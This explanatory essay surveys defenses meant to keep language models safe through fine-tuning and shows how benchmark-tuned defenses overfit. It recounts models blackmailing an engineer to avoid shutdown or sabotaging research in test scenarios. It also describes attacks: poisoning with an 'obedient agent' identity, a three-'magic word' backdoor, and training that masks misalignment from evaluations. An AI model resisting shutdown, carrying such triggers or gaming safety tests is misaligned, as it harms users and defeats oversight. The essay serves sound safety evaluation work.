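# How safety-retention methods overfit the benchmarks used to evaluate them, and how to test for it

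## What safety-retention methods are and how they are usually scored

A safety-retention method, or defense, is a procedure meant to preserve a language model's safe behavior when someone trains the model further. Before release, developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Customers then fine-tune those models, which means they continue the training on a smaller dataset of their own, such as support tickets or medical questions. Fine-tuning often weakens the refusals, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) counted 24 methods for preventing this, all published within about a year. Researchers usually support such a method with results on a few public sets of harmful prompts. A method can overfit these benchmarks, meaning that it improves a model's score on the prompts by more than it improves the behavior they are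 meant to measure.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, put 330 harmful requests to two chat models before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the authors reported the share of replies with the worst grade. Ten harmful question-and-answer pairs, at a cost of under $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. The more surprising result came from Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers. One pass through Alpaca took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. (The two starting rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ because the system prompts did.)

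Newer open models show the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training on 256 safety examples. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that draw a response judged harmful, was then 0% on HEx-PHI, the test set from the 2023 work. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised it to 85.7%. Other skills suffered much less. The same fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a copy trained on science questions from 90.9% to 77.4%.

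Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the example answers more probable. This objective does not reward refusing harmful requests. Researchers disagree about how fine-tuning weakens safety. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) locates the weakness in the first few words of a reply, where safety training has most of its effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several competing explanations, such as that further training moves the weights out of a "safe basin" of settings.

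Guo and colleagues tested another popular explanation, that a few unusual examples push the weights directly against safety. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples that pushed least in that direction, and ASR still passed 52% in every condition. Their own explanation is that the model keeps its tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply outweighs it. Refusal words still gain probability through the middle and late layers, but compliance words gain more. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of refusal's original lead over compliance.

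Repairing the model also took little data, with ten safety examples bringing ASR back to 0%. If ten examples can move the score that far, a low ASR is easy to obtain and is weak evidence about how the model handles requests unlike those in the safety data.

The size of the loss also depends heavily on the fine-tuning method and the task. Many users train with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small add-on to them. After 100 Alpaca examples, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of only 2.4% with LoRA, against 75.4% with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, its ASR with LoRA was 44.8%. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on three harmless datasets. Its ASR was 66.0% after training on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and 46.4% after Python code, but only 6.2% after film-review sentiment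 (SST-2), so a defense tested only on the film reviews would have had almost no safety loss to prevent.

### Before, during and after

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, sort defenses by the moment at which they act.

Some methods act before fine-tuning, while the developer is still training the model to be safe. One example is Vaccine, from the same research group, which had noticed that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's internal representations of safety prompts. Vaccine adds small disturbances to those representations during safety training so that the model learns to give the safe answer despite them. This is meant to make later shifts less damaging.

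Other methods act during fine-tuning. *Antibody* (2026) describes SafeInstr as mixing safety examples into the user's data. These examples, called a safety mix, pair harmful requests with refusals or safe answers. This is probably the most intuitive defense, because it keeps training the model on refusals it might otherwise lose.

A third group of methods modifies the model after fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one of them, SafeLoRA. It takes two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without, and subtracts the weights of one from the other. The difference shows the directions in which safety training moved the weights. After a user fine-tunes with LoRA, SafeLoRA projects the learned update onto those directions. Where the projection differs from the original update by more than a set threshold, the projection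 replaces the original. SafeLoRA needs no further training and no safety data, but someone has to choose the threshold.

### The standard protocol

Papers on these methods mostly follow the same recipe. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, compare eight defenses, including their own, and their numbers are typical of the scale:

1. They train an instruction-following model on 5,000 prompt-and-answer pairs labeled safe. The result is the aligned model, whose behavior the defense is supposed to preserve.
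2. They fine-tune it for 20 passes on 1,000 examples of a task, such as SST-2 or GSM8K, after mixing in harmful requests with harmful answers.
3. They put 700 other harmful prompts to the fine-tuned model, and a classifier decides which replies count as harmful.
4. They measure accuracy on 200 test examples of the task.

They apply each defense at its own stage and compare it with a run that has no defense. In their main experiment, harmful pairs make up half the fine-tuning data, a high share compared with the 10% that Alssum and colleagues, and Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Anchor*, use by default.

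Step 3 yields the ASR, which is a simple fraction:

ASR = (prompts whose response the judge marks harmful) ÷ (all prompts in the set)

The judge is the model or rule that scores each response. Huang and colleagues found three kinds in use: a moderation classifier, GPT-4 grading on a five-point scale, and a search for stock refusal phrases. Many papers call the result a "harmful score", but scores from different judges measure different things.

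Retention is measured relative to the aligned model, so readers need to know that model's score too. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, Entesari and Fazlyab report a harmful score of 35.0% for the aligned model, 54.6% after undefended fine-tuning and 34.0% with their own method, which counts as success under the protocol. Their method also fully succeeds by this standard on Llama-3.1-8B, where the scores were 78.6%, 91.0% and 77.6%. But that model still gave harmful answers to more than three-quarters of the prompts, and the alignment step itself had raised its harmful score from 55.3% to 78.6%.

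The easiest way to preserve a model's safety during fine-tuning is to stop it from learning anything, so evaluations also measure task accuracy. On GSM8K, SafeLoRA kept Qwen-3.5-4B's harmful score at 35.8%, about where it started, but the model solved only 13.5% of the math problems. It solved 63.3% when fine-tuned with no defense, and the aligned model had solved 17.0% before fine-tuning. In that run, SafeLoRA seems to have removed the task improvement from fine-tuning as well as the harm.

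The same defense can perform very differently from paper to paper, even though the protocol looks standardized. Vaccine lowered the average harmful score from 70.7% to 62.5% in tests by Lu and colleagues, but in Entesari and Fazlyab's tests on SST-2, Qwen-3.5-4B did worse with Vaccine (68.8%) than with no defense (54.6%). SafeLoRA did well in that same comparison (36.3%) but badly on SST-2 in experiments by Alssum and colleagues (72.4%, against 78.3% undefended). These papers use different models, doses of harmful data and judges, and the published numbers don't show which difference is responsible. Hossain and colleagues found that over 60% of their 24 defenses had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method shared.

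### No test set for the old task

The concern that new training degrades old behavior long predates chat models. In continual learning, the study of systems that learn one task after another, it is called catastrophic forgetting. Alssum and colleagues use this framework, treating safety as the old task and the user's data as the new one. The aim is to learn the new task while keeping the model's loss (its error) on the safety data roughly unchanged.

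The borrowing works well for designing defenses but less well for scoring them. Suppose a researcher teaches a network to recognize birds and then cars. To check for forgetting, the researcher reruns the bird test on labeled photographs from the same source as the training photographs. This works because the experiment defines bird recognition as performance on photographs of that kind. No dataset defines safety in this way, because a safe model should refuse harmful requests in general, including requests that nobody has thought of yet, in any language or format.

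Qi and colleagues based the HEx-PHI safety benchmark on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their policies. It has 11 categories with 30 prompts each. The benchmark was carefully built and broader than its predecessors, but it still uses only 30 prompts to represent everything a person might ask about malware.

The choice of prompts matters because fine-tuning weakens some refusals more than others. In the 2023 experiments with harmless data, malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than the other categories. The researchers suspected that an imbalance in the original safety data was the cause, but could not confirm it. A test set with few prompts from those four categories will give a lower ASR for the same model.

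Adding more prompts of the same kind does not solve this. With 700 prompts and an ASR of 34%, sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. That margin describes how the model would do on further prompts from the same source. Using 70,000 prompts from that source would shrink the margin but still not show how the model handles requests from elsewhere.

Even within a single set, an average can hide large changes on a few examples. Entesari and Fazlyab show this with a short proof about the loss on safety examples. Suppose a method guarantees that this loss rises by no more than 0.1 on average. The loss could rise by 1.9 on one example in twenty and not at all on the others, and the average rise would be 0.095, within the guarantee. Their own method limits the share of examples that get much worse, which is a better target but still depends on a fixed safety dataset.

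The model should also keep answering harmless requests. ASR does not measure this, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. Alssum and colleagues tested for it with harmless prompts that sound alarming. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, the undefended model refused 1.3% of these prompts. The model refused 18.0% with Lisa, a defense that alternates between task data and safety data, and 14.4% with DER, which replays stored safety examples and holds the model to its original outputs on them. Both methods reduced ASR to below 3%.

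### Goodhart's law and the gap between two gains

A small sample of test items is tolerable as long as nobody optimizes for it. Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Marilyn Strathern later put the idea in its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks. A score is informative only while it tracks the ability it is meant to measure, and it does so less closely once developers train on the test items, report results selectively or tune models to please the raters.

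The mathematical version is short. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the true goal G as the measured proxy M plus a discrepancy ξ:

G = M + ξ

Optimizing then means selecting for ever higher values of M. At best, G rises too. In the weak case, further optimization does not improve G. In what the literature calls the strong case, the expected value of G falls as M rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome is worse the more often very large discrepancies between M and G occur, relative to very large values of G. A search for extreme values of M tends to find cases where M and G differ widely.

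Experiments show the pattern in training as well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimized a system against a learned stand-in for human judgment. The proxy score kept rising while true performance peaked and then declined. ("True" performance was itself the output of a second, fixed model, so the experiment is somewhat artificial.)

For a safety-retention method, M is the refusal of prompts in the benchmark and G is the refusal of harmful requests at large. The pressure is usually milder than in the Gao experiment, since researchers adjust a method some number of times and stop. One should probably expect improvements that carry over only in part, more often than improvements that turn into harm. This suggests measuring the problem as a difference between two gains:

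- benchmark gain = ASR without the defense − ASR with it, on the benchmark
- wider gain = the same difference, over the wider range of harmful requests
- overfitting = benchmark gain − wider gain

In a hypothetical example, a defense cuts ASR from 70% to 6% on a public prompt set, but only to 30% on fresh prompts. The reductions are 64 and 40 points, so the overfitting is 24 points. The defense is still useful, but a paper that reported only the public set would overstate its benefit by 60%.

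Comparing gains is fairer than comparing final scores, because some prompt sets are harder than others with or without a defense. But if the undefended model already refuses nearly all the fresh prompts, no defense can gain much on them, and the gap between the gains will look like overfitting even when it isn't. The undefended score therefore has to appear beside every gain. The wider gain can't be measured directly, because nobody can test every request. The best available substitute is a held-out test, with prompts, formats, judges or attacks that weren't used to build or tune the defense.

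Overfitting can enter by three routes, one of which is the data. If the requests in a safety mix resemble the test prompts, the model learns to refuse prompts like those in the test. Papers often draw both from one collection. BeaverTails, for example, supplies the harmful training examples, the test prompts and the judge in both Lu et al. and Entesari and Fazlyab. Even when no prompt appears in both sets, the training and test prompts are still of the same kind.

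A defense can also overfit a benchmark through the choice of its settings. Every defense has values that researchers must choose, such as SafeLoRA's threshold, the share of safety examples in a mix, or the weight on a safety penalty. If researchers try twenty values and keep the one with the lowest ASR on the test prompts, that score partly reflects how well the defense works and partly a lucky fit to those prompts. A search for overlap between the training data and the test prompts would find nothing, because no test prompt has entered the training data.

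The last way a defense can overfit its benchmark is through the choice of attack. The people who built the defense usually choose the fine-tuning runs used to test it, including the dataset, length and learning rate. When Lu and colleagues trained for longer than earlier papers had, the harmful score rose above 30% within ten passes through the data for several older defenses. They were promoting a rival method, and they ran the older ones at their recommended settings, which may not suit a longer run. Even so, a defense that works only for short training runs is overfitted to tests that use short runs.

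### Three threat models

How much the choice of attack matters depends on whom the defense is meant to stop. A threat model describes who might weaken the model's safety, what access they have and what they can do. Work on fine-tuning involves three threat models.

| Threat model | Who controls what | What a retention claim asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss | A well-meaning user picks ordinary data and ordinary settings | Safety stays near its starting level across typical uses |
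| Poisoned data sent to a fine-tuning service | The attacker picks the data; the service runs the training and the defense | No dataset within stated limits removes the refusals |
| Attacker with the weights | The attacker picks the data, the settings and the method | No attack within a stated budget removes the refusals |

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) distinguishes average-case safety, which concerns whether a typical user will remove the safeguards by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns whether any adversary can remove them on purpose. Evidence for one can be nearly useless as evidence for the other.

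Accidental safety loss is a question of average-case behavior, so a fair test samples realistic tasks and training settings and reports how ASR changes across them. Averaging over those runs is legitimate if the sample resembles what users do and the report also shows the occasional bad run. A good result shows only that a model is likely to stay safe. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that there is no reliable way to certify that a model is still safe after fine-tuning, and recommends retesting after every update, as software engineers do.

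When a provider offers fine-tuning as a service, a claim that a method preserves safety has to hold for the worst data a user could upload. In the setting Huang and colleagues describe, users upload whatever they like, while the provider controls the training and may filter or modify the upload. They treat harmless fine-tuning as the special case in which the harmful share is zero. Testing at the customary 10% harmful data is not enough to show robustness to poisoning, because an attacker can upload a larger share. Alssum and colleagues tested larger shares on LwF, a defense that keeps the model's internal representations close to those of the safe version. Its attack success rate (ASR) on GSM8K was 2.7% with 10% harmful data and 55.6% with 20%.

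An attacker can also send data designed to get past moderation tools or safety tests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that taught the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent. The examples contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools tested flagged them. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the harmfulness measure from 0% to 87.3%. In another experiment, the researchers combined 100 ordinary safety examples with 100 harmful ones whose requests ended in three "magic words". The resulting model looked nearly safe on the plain test prompts, at 4.2%, and a provider who ran only this standard test would have approved it. With the magic words added to each prompt, the figure was 63.3%.

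An attacker who holds the weights has the most freedom. The attacker runs the fine-tuning, so defenses that act during or after it are useless, leaving only protection built in before release. The durability study compares such a model to a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover explosives. A claim about the safety of open weights likewise needs to specify the attacker's tools and time.

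An evaluation also needs to report the worst result, not just the mean. The study uses TAR as its example, a defense that aims to keep a model from recovering knowledge useful for weapons. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported the average in their main table. In the biology tests, 20 of the attacks used the same dataset with different training settings, and one that used LoRA largely broke the safeguard, as the developers' own results showed. The average measures how well the defense resists an adversary who picks an attack at random, but a real adversary would pick LoRA. For this reason, later frameworks such as TamperBench search for damaging attack settings separately for each model.

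## Choosing safety data that does more than match the benchmark

A safety mix trains the model on refusals while it learns the user's task, which offsets some of the drift toward compliance. The mix is usually small. Alssum and colleagues set it at 5% of the task data, citing earlier work in which larger shares led models to refuse harmless requests.

Training on these examples directly teaches the model to refuse only the requests in the mix. How it responds to other requests depends on what it learns from them. Suppose the mix consists of one-sentence commands such as "Explain how to forge a prescription." A model could learn to refuse harmful requests in general, requests about those particular topics, or short commands that contain alarming words. All three habits fit the training data equally well and would score well on a benchmark of short commands about the same topics. They would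 differ only on other inputs, such as a long story that ends in a harmful request or a harmless question that contains an alarming word.

### Replay, and what DER preserves

Continual-learning researchers call this kind of practice replay. The model rehearses stored examples of an old task, kept in a "buffer", while it learns a new one. Dark Experience Replay (DER), the method that Alssum and colleagues favored in their 2025 comparison, stores something extra with each example: the original model's logits. These are the raw scores that a model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it turns them into probabilities. During fine-tuning, DER penalizes the model for moving away from the stored scores. One formula covers both kinds of replay:

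loss = task error + β × (error on the stored refusals) + α × (squared distance from the stored logits)

Plain replay sets α to zero, which makes it the same thing as a safety mix. DER sets β to zero.

Alssum and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B for safety on 10,000 prompts from the "vanilla" part of WildJailbreak, a public dataset. These prompts are direct requests that don't try to trick the model. Half were harmful and half only sounded harmful. DER's buffer held 250 examples from the same data, or 500 for the code task. After fine-tuning on harmless data, average ASR was at most 0.7% with DER and as high as 66.0% without a defense. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, average ASR with DER ranged from 1.7% to 5.9%.

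The test prompts came from AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI, which is a stricter test than drawing the buffer and the test prompts from one collection, as some papers do. But these sets also consist mostly of direct requests, and the paper reports only the average across the three. DER evidently also protects against direct requests from other collections, but the experiment wasn't designed to show whether it protects against requests in other forms. Shrinking the buffer to 50 examples raised ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5% on poisoned math data. Fifty examples can't cover the range of harmful requests, so either the model generalizes very well from them or the test prompts are easy to cover.

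DER's lead over its rivals is also narrower than the paper's summary suggests. On the poisoned data, Lisa had a lower ASR than DER on math and code, and LwF had a lower one on film reviews. The paper favors DER for its balance of safety and task accuracy, and because its ASR was still only 4.8% when 30% of the math data was harmful.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) later separated the two terms of the formula in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row (code, German summaries and science questions) with a buffer of 500 WildJailbreak examples. The released version of Mistral they started from was not very safe, with an ASR of 52.1% on HarmBench, another public set of harmful prompts. Training without a defense raised the ASR to 69.6% on average. With DER it was 46.7%, and with plain replay of refusals it was 1.0%.

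DER copies the original model, including its faults. In the 2025 study, the original model had just gone through safety training on thousands of prompts from the buffer's own source, so copying it was enough. Copying an off-the-shelf model may not be enough, because it may not have had comparable training.

Plain replay looks much better on these numbers, and its gain carried over to three more harmful-prompt sets, with an ASR of 2.0% or less on each. But the same Mistral models refused 66.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 13.0% for the original model. The buffer may explain this, because a model could fit all 500 of its examples by refusing every direct request that sounds alarming. The 350 harmful prompts were direct requests paired with refusals, while the 150 harmless ones imitated jailbreaks (prompts that use tricks to get around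 a refusal) and were paired with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test this explanation, but they did try a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, combined with DER's logit matching. In the two task orders they tested, it cut refusals of harmless prompts by 11 to 15 points and raised ASR by 1 to 6 points.

So the low ASR on all four prompt sets, which consist mainly of plain requests, is weaker evidence of broad protection than it seems.

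### The same request inside a math problem

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, that mixing in safety data can protect against harmful requests in one format much better than in another. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for six passes on the GSM8K math problems and added one pass through 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers. They noticed that these requests resembled those in AdvBench and DirectHarm4. Most were a single sentence ordering the model to help with something harmful.

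The contrasting test, GSM-Danger, consists of 100 prompts that GPT-4 wrote to begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. In one, Billy works out how many packs of beer to buy for a party, then decides to write a post urging his friends to hold a drunk-driving competition.

The table gives ASR when both training and testing used the chat:llama template, which puts Meta's recommended safety instructions before every prompt. The last column shows the drop in ASR due to the mix as a fraction of the rise due to fine-tuning.

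| Test set | Original model | After GSM8K | After GSM8K with the mix | Share of the loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0% | 0.32% | 0% | 100% |
| DirectHarm4 | 0.75% | 15.75% | 2.5% | 88% |
| GSM-Danger | 0% | 38% | 12% | 68% |

AdvBench is nearly useless here because the undefended model failed on fewer than two of its 520 prompts. A paper that reported only AdvBench would have shown a near-perfect score for a model that complied with about one in eight of the disguised requests.

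The transfer to GSM-Danger was partial but substantial. When fine-tuning damages two test sets to very different degrees, the share of the loss prevented is a fairer comparison than the gain in points. GSM-Danger gained 26 points and DirectHarm4 gained 13, simply because fine-tuning had done more damage to GSM-Danger, so comparing points would suggest that the mix worked best on the format it didn't contain. The mix also prevented a smaller share of the loss on GSM-Danger with the two other chat templates tested, 44% and 76%, compared with all of the loss on DirectHarm4.

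This evidence is only suggestive. The results for the mix come from a single run, and with 100 prompts a score of 12% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. All 100 prompts also contain the same request, taken from AdvBench, for a social media post encouraging dangerous behavior such as drunk driving or drug use, so GSM-Danger tests a new format but not a new topic.

The result is also confounded because GSM-Danger prompts both differ from the safety mix and resemble the task data. Six passes through GSM8K had taught the model to answer prompts in that format. (Researchers use the term conditional misalignment for bad behavior that appears mainly in contexts resembling the training data.) The experiment can't show whether the mix fell short because it contained no refusals in that format or because the math training pushed hardest toward compliance there.

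Changing the template lowered ASR on GSM-Danger more than adding safety examples did. When Lyu and colleagues left the safety instructions out of training and added them only at test time, ASR was 5% without safety examples in the training mix and 4% with them. They recommend this as a defense in its own right. The method doesn't train on harmful requests, so it can't overfit to a particular set of them.

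### Training on the evaluation's own scenarios

Anthropic had a similar problem with a different kind of safety failure. In an earlier study, the company placed models in fictional dilemmas where misconduct would serve the model's goals. Some models blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown, for example. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to remove this behavior from Anthropic's own models. It uses three tests, which give the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

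Claude first wrote tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the test, and the researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behavior in a similar situation. The researchers then generated better answers by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

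Training on test-like scenarios almost solved the problem on the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, held out from training, that looks for a wider range of misbehavior, and they report that the training did not reduce misalignment on that audit. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

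The researchers got a better result from data that looked quite different from the test scenarios. In their "difficult advice" conversations, a user asks for help with an ethical dilemma and the model gives a thoughtful answer. In the test scenarios, the model faces the dilemma itself and acts on its decision by using software tools. Training on 3 million tokens of advice matched the best result from the test-like data, which took about 28 times as much text. The model trained on advice also did better in an older version of the audit.

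The advice set's better results may not come only from its dissimilarity to the test, because its answers also differed in quality from those in the scenario sets. The last step in making the advice data was to have Claude rewrite each response to fit the principles that Anthropic has set out for its models. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the starting point. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. The researchers think examples work best when they explain why an action is right.

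Other experiments in the same work give more direct evidence that variety helps. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories were only about ordinary difficult conversations. In another experiment, the researchers took an existing set of harmful chat requests and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need to use. Scores on the three tests then improved faster, even though the users' requests had not changed.

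All of this concerns alignment training, which puts good behavior into a model, not whether that behavior survives later fine-tuning. Anthropic's closest test of retention was to follow the training on documents with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The benefit lasted, but the reinforcement learning was also aimed at harmlessness, unlike fine-tuning on a customer's math problems or support tickets. *Teaching Claude Why* shows how a safety evaluation can stop being informative, but not that the benefit of advice-like data would survive a customer's fine-tuning.

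### When matching is the right choice

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train on matched data when the problem is narrow, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak. The same reasoning applies to retention. If a company fine-tunes a math tutor and finds that it answers harmful requests inside math problems, the company should add refusals in that format to its training mix. After that, a low harmfulness score on such prompts is evidence that the company fixed this failure, but no longer evidence that the model is safe in general.

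Some evidence also supports choosing safety data that targets a model's weak points. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked a model harmful questions from the Aegis dataset and sorted the questions by whether it had refused. They paired every question with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned on each group separately. On all three models they tried, fine-tuning on the questions the model had answered gave better protection than fine-tuning on the ones it had refused.

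Adding carelessly chosen safety data can make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues added 1% safety data to each of seven tasks. The average attack success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 20% to 59% with randomly chosen examples from BeaverTails, but fell to 7.5% with randomly chosen examples from Aegis. They attribute the increase to low-quality examples in BeaverTails.

The paper's own method, DataRx, compares the dataset's safe answer with the model's current answer. It measures how close each answer is, in the model's internal representations, to typical refusals and to typical harmful answers, then picks the examples where the safe answer is most clearly an improvement. With BeaverTails, this selection brought ASR to 13.7%. The paper also tested a method from *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki et al., 2025), which keeps only refusals and spreads them evenly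 over categories of harm. That gave 27.9%. With Aegis, the two methods were much closer, at 4.3% and 6.0%, so careful selection seems to matter most when the pool is poor.

Researchers can choose safety data that targets a model's weaknesses without compromising the test, as long as they find those weaknesses with prompts from outside the benchmark. But targeting weaknesses leaves gaps in coverage. Adding more Aegis data sometimes made ASR rise again, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a selection with limited coverage may overfit to "local risk patterns".

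### Relevance, diversity and timing

*SPARD* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) studied this tension between relevance and coverage. It mixed GSM8K with harmful question-and-answer pairs and chose safety examples by their similarity to the combined data. ASR was 68.8% with the least similar examples, fell to 11.4% as similarity increased, then rose to 16.6% with the most similar examples. The paper attributes the final rise to redundancy, since examples that all resemble the same few training items also resemble each other and leave other harms uncovered.

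Their answer is to score whole sets of examples instead of single ones. Each example *i* gets a relevance score *q*, its highest similarity to anything in the fine-tuning data. The probability of choosing a set C is then

P(C) ∝ (product of all *q*²ᵝ in C) × det(L)

where L is the table of similarities between the examples in the set, and det is its determinant. The determinant is large when the examples differ and close to zero when two of them are nearly the same. For a pair with similarity *s*, it is 1 − *s*².

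A made-up case shows the trade-off between relevance and variety, with β set to 4 as in the paper. Two examples that each have relevance 0.95 and a mutual similarity of 0.95 score 0.44 × 0.0975, or about 0.04. A less relevant but more varied pair, with relevance 0.85 and a mutual similarity of 0.2, scores higher, at 0.074 × 0.96, or about 0.07.

SPARD combines this selection with a training rule. After each step on the user's data, it checks the model's error on a safety example. If the error exceeds a limit, SPARD moves the weights back toward the region where the limit holds. Under this rule, average ASR over four attacks was 15.9% with random safety examples, 16.5% with the most relevant ones and 9.5% with the combined selection, so selecting for relevance alone was no better than selecting at random. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the choice of data hardly mattered, with an ASR of about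 75% for both the most similar examples and the combined selection.

In these experiments, the pool of safety examples, the harmful training data and the test prompts are all splits of the same four collections. Two of the four are machine rewordings of the other two, so the pool may also contain near-duplicates of test prompts. A safety example that resembles the harmful training data will therefore usually resemble the test prompts too. This gives a method that selects such examples an advantage that it might not have against harmful requests from other sources.

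*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that safety data resembling the later task gives less durable protection, which seems at first to contradict SPARD. The researchers trained Llama-2 models to follow instructions and be safe, using 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples similar to a later task, dissimilar to it or chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the models on that task and tested them on HEx-PHI. The models trained on dissimilar safety data gave harmful answers less often, by up to 10.33 percentage points.

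That maximum is not typical. For the 7B model with 5,000 safety examples and no further defense, dissimilar data had an advantage of 5 points after training on Alpaca and about 3 after training on SAMSum, a set of chat summaries. After training on 100 explicitly harmful examples, similar data had the lower, safer score, 67.0% compared with 69.7%. Each score comes from about 300 prompts and has a sampling error of around 5 points, so many of the gaps could be noise, although most of them favor dissimilar data. Using the full set of 7,700 examples gave a lower score than the 5,000 dissimilar examples on all four tasks. A provider who can get more safety data probably gains more from adding it than from selecting examples by similarity.

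The two findings may be compatible because the safety data was used at different times. Hsiung and colleagues used it only before the task training. If the model learned to refuse mainly in a region close to the task, the task training could overwrite what it learned. In SPARD, the safety examples are present throughout the task training, so the ones near the task can correct the damage. When Chen and colleagues tried the similarity-based selections in their own setting, the order reversed, with an ASR of 16.5% for the similar examples and 58.8% for the dissimilar ones. Their fine-tuning data contained harmful pairs, which may also have favored similar examples. The timing explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by changing the timing alone.

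It seems reasonable to include examples in the style of the task in a safety data mix, and to cover many harms and formats. Neither guarantees that the protection will extend beyond what the mix covers, so the builder has to measure that.

### The leave-out test

A direct way to measure transfer is to leave something out of the safety data and test whether the model is still protected against it. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a test like this for a defense that uses reference models to choose which tokens in the user's data to train on. The researchers left all privacy-related requests out of the harmful data for one reference model, then added harmful privacy examples to the user's data. The defense still preserved safety much better than standard fine-tuning did. The test covered only one category and did not change the format, so a fuller version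 would vary both.

1. **Label the data.** Apply one list of harm categories and one list of formats to both the safety pool and the test prompts, because public datasets divide harms in different ways. Formats might include commands, questions, role-play, stories with the request at the end and prompts in the style of the user's task.
2. **Choose what to leave out.** Fine-tune once without a defense and pick categories and formats that suffer clear damage, since only those leave room for a gain.
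3. **Build two mixes of the same size.** One contains everything. The other lacks the chosen categories or formats, with extra examples of the remaining kinds to make up the number. Search the text as well as the labels, since a request about stealing bank details might be filed under privacy instead of fraud. Remove the same material from anything else that shapes the defense, including reference models and the prompts used to choose settings.
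4. **Train and test.** Fine-tune the model without a defense, with the full mix and with the reduced mix, using the same task data and settings and several random seeds. Test each version on the included and the excluded kinds of request, and on harmless questions about the excluded topics.

The basic comparison is the share of the loss prevented on included and on excluded requests, calculated for the reduced mix as in the table above. A large difference is a sign of overfitting to the contents of the mix. But excluded requests may simply be harder to protect, so a second comparison looks at the excluded requests alone:

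transfer = (undefended ASR − ASR with the reduced mix) ÷ (undefended ASR − ASR with the full mix)

Suppose fraud is the excluded category and ASR on fraud prompts is 50% without a defense, 5% with the full mix and 20% with the reduced one. Transfer is 30 ÷ 45, or 67%, so two-thirds of the protection against fraud requests doesn't depend on fraud examples in the mix. Because the prompts are the same in every run, their difficulty can't explain the result.

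The harmless questions help catch a mix that passes the transfer test only because the model refuses too much. Plain replay on Mistral would probably score well on transfer, since it left the model refusing most things that sounded dangerous. If refusals of harmless fraud questions ("How do banks detect stolen cards?") rise sharply along with the transfer score, the mix has made the model more likely to refuse, but not necessarily better at recognizing harm.

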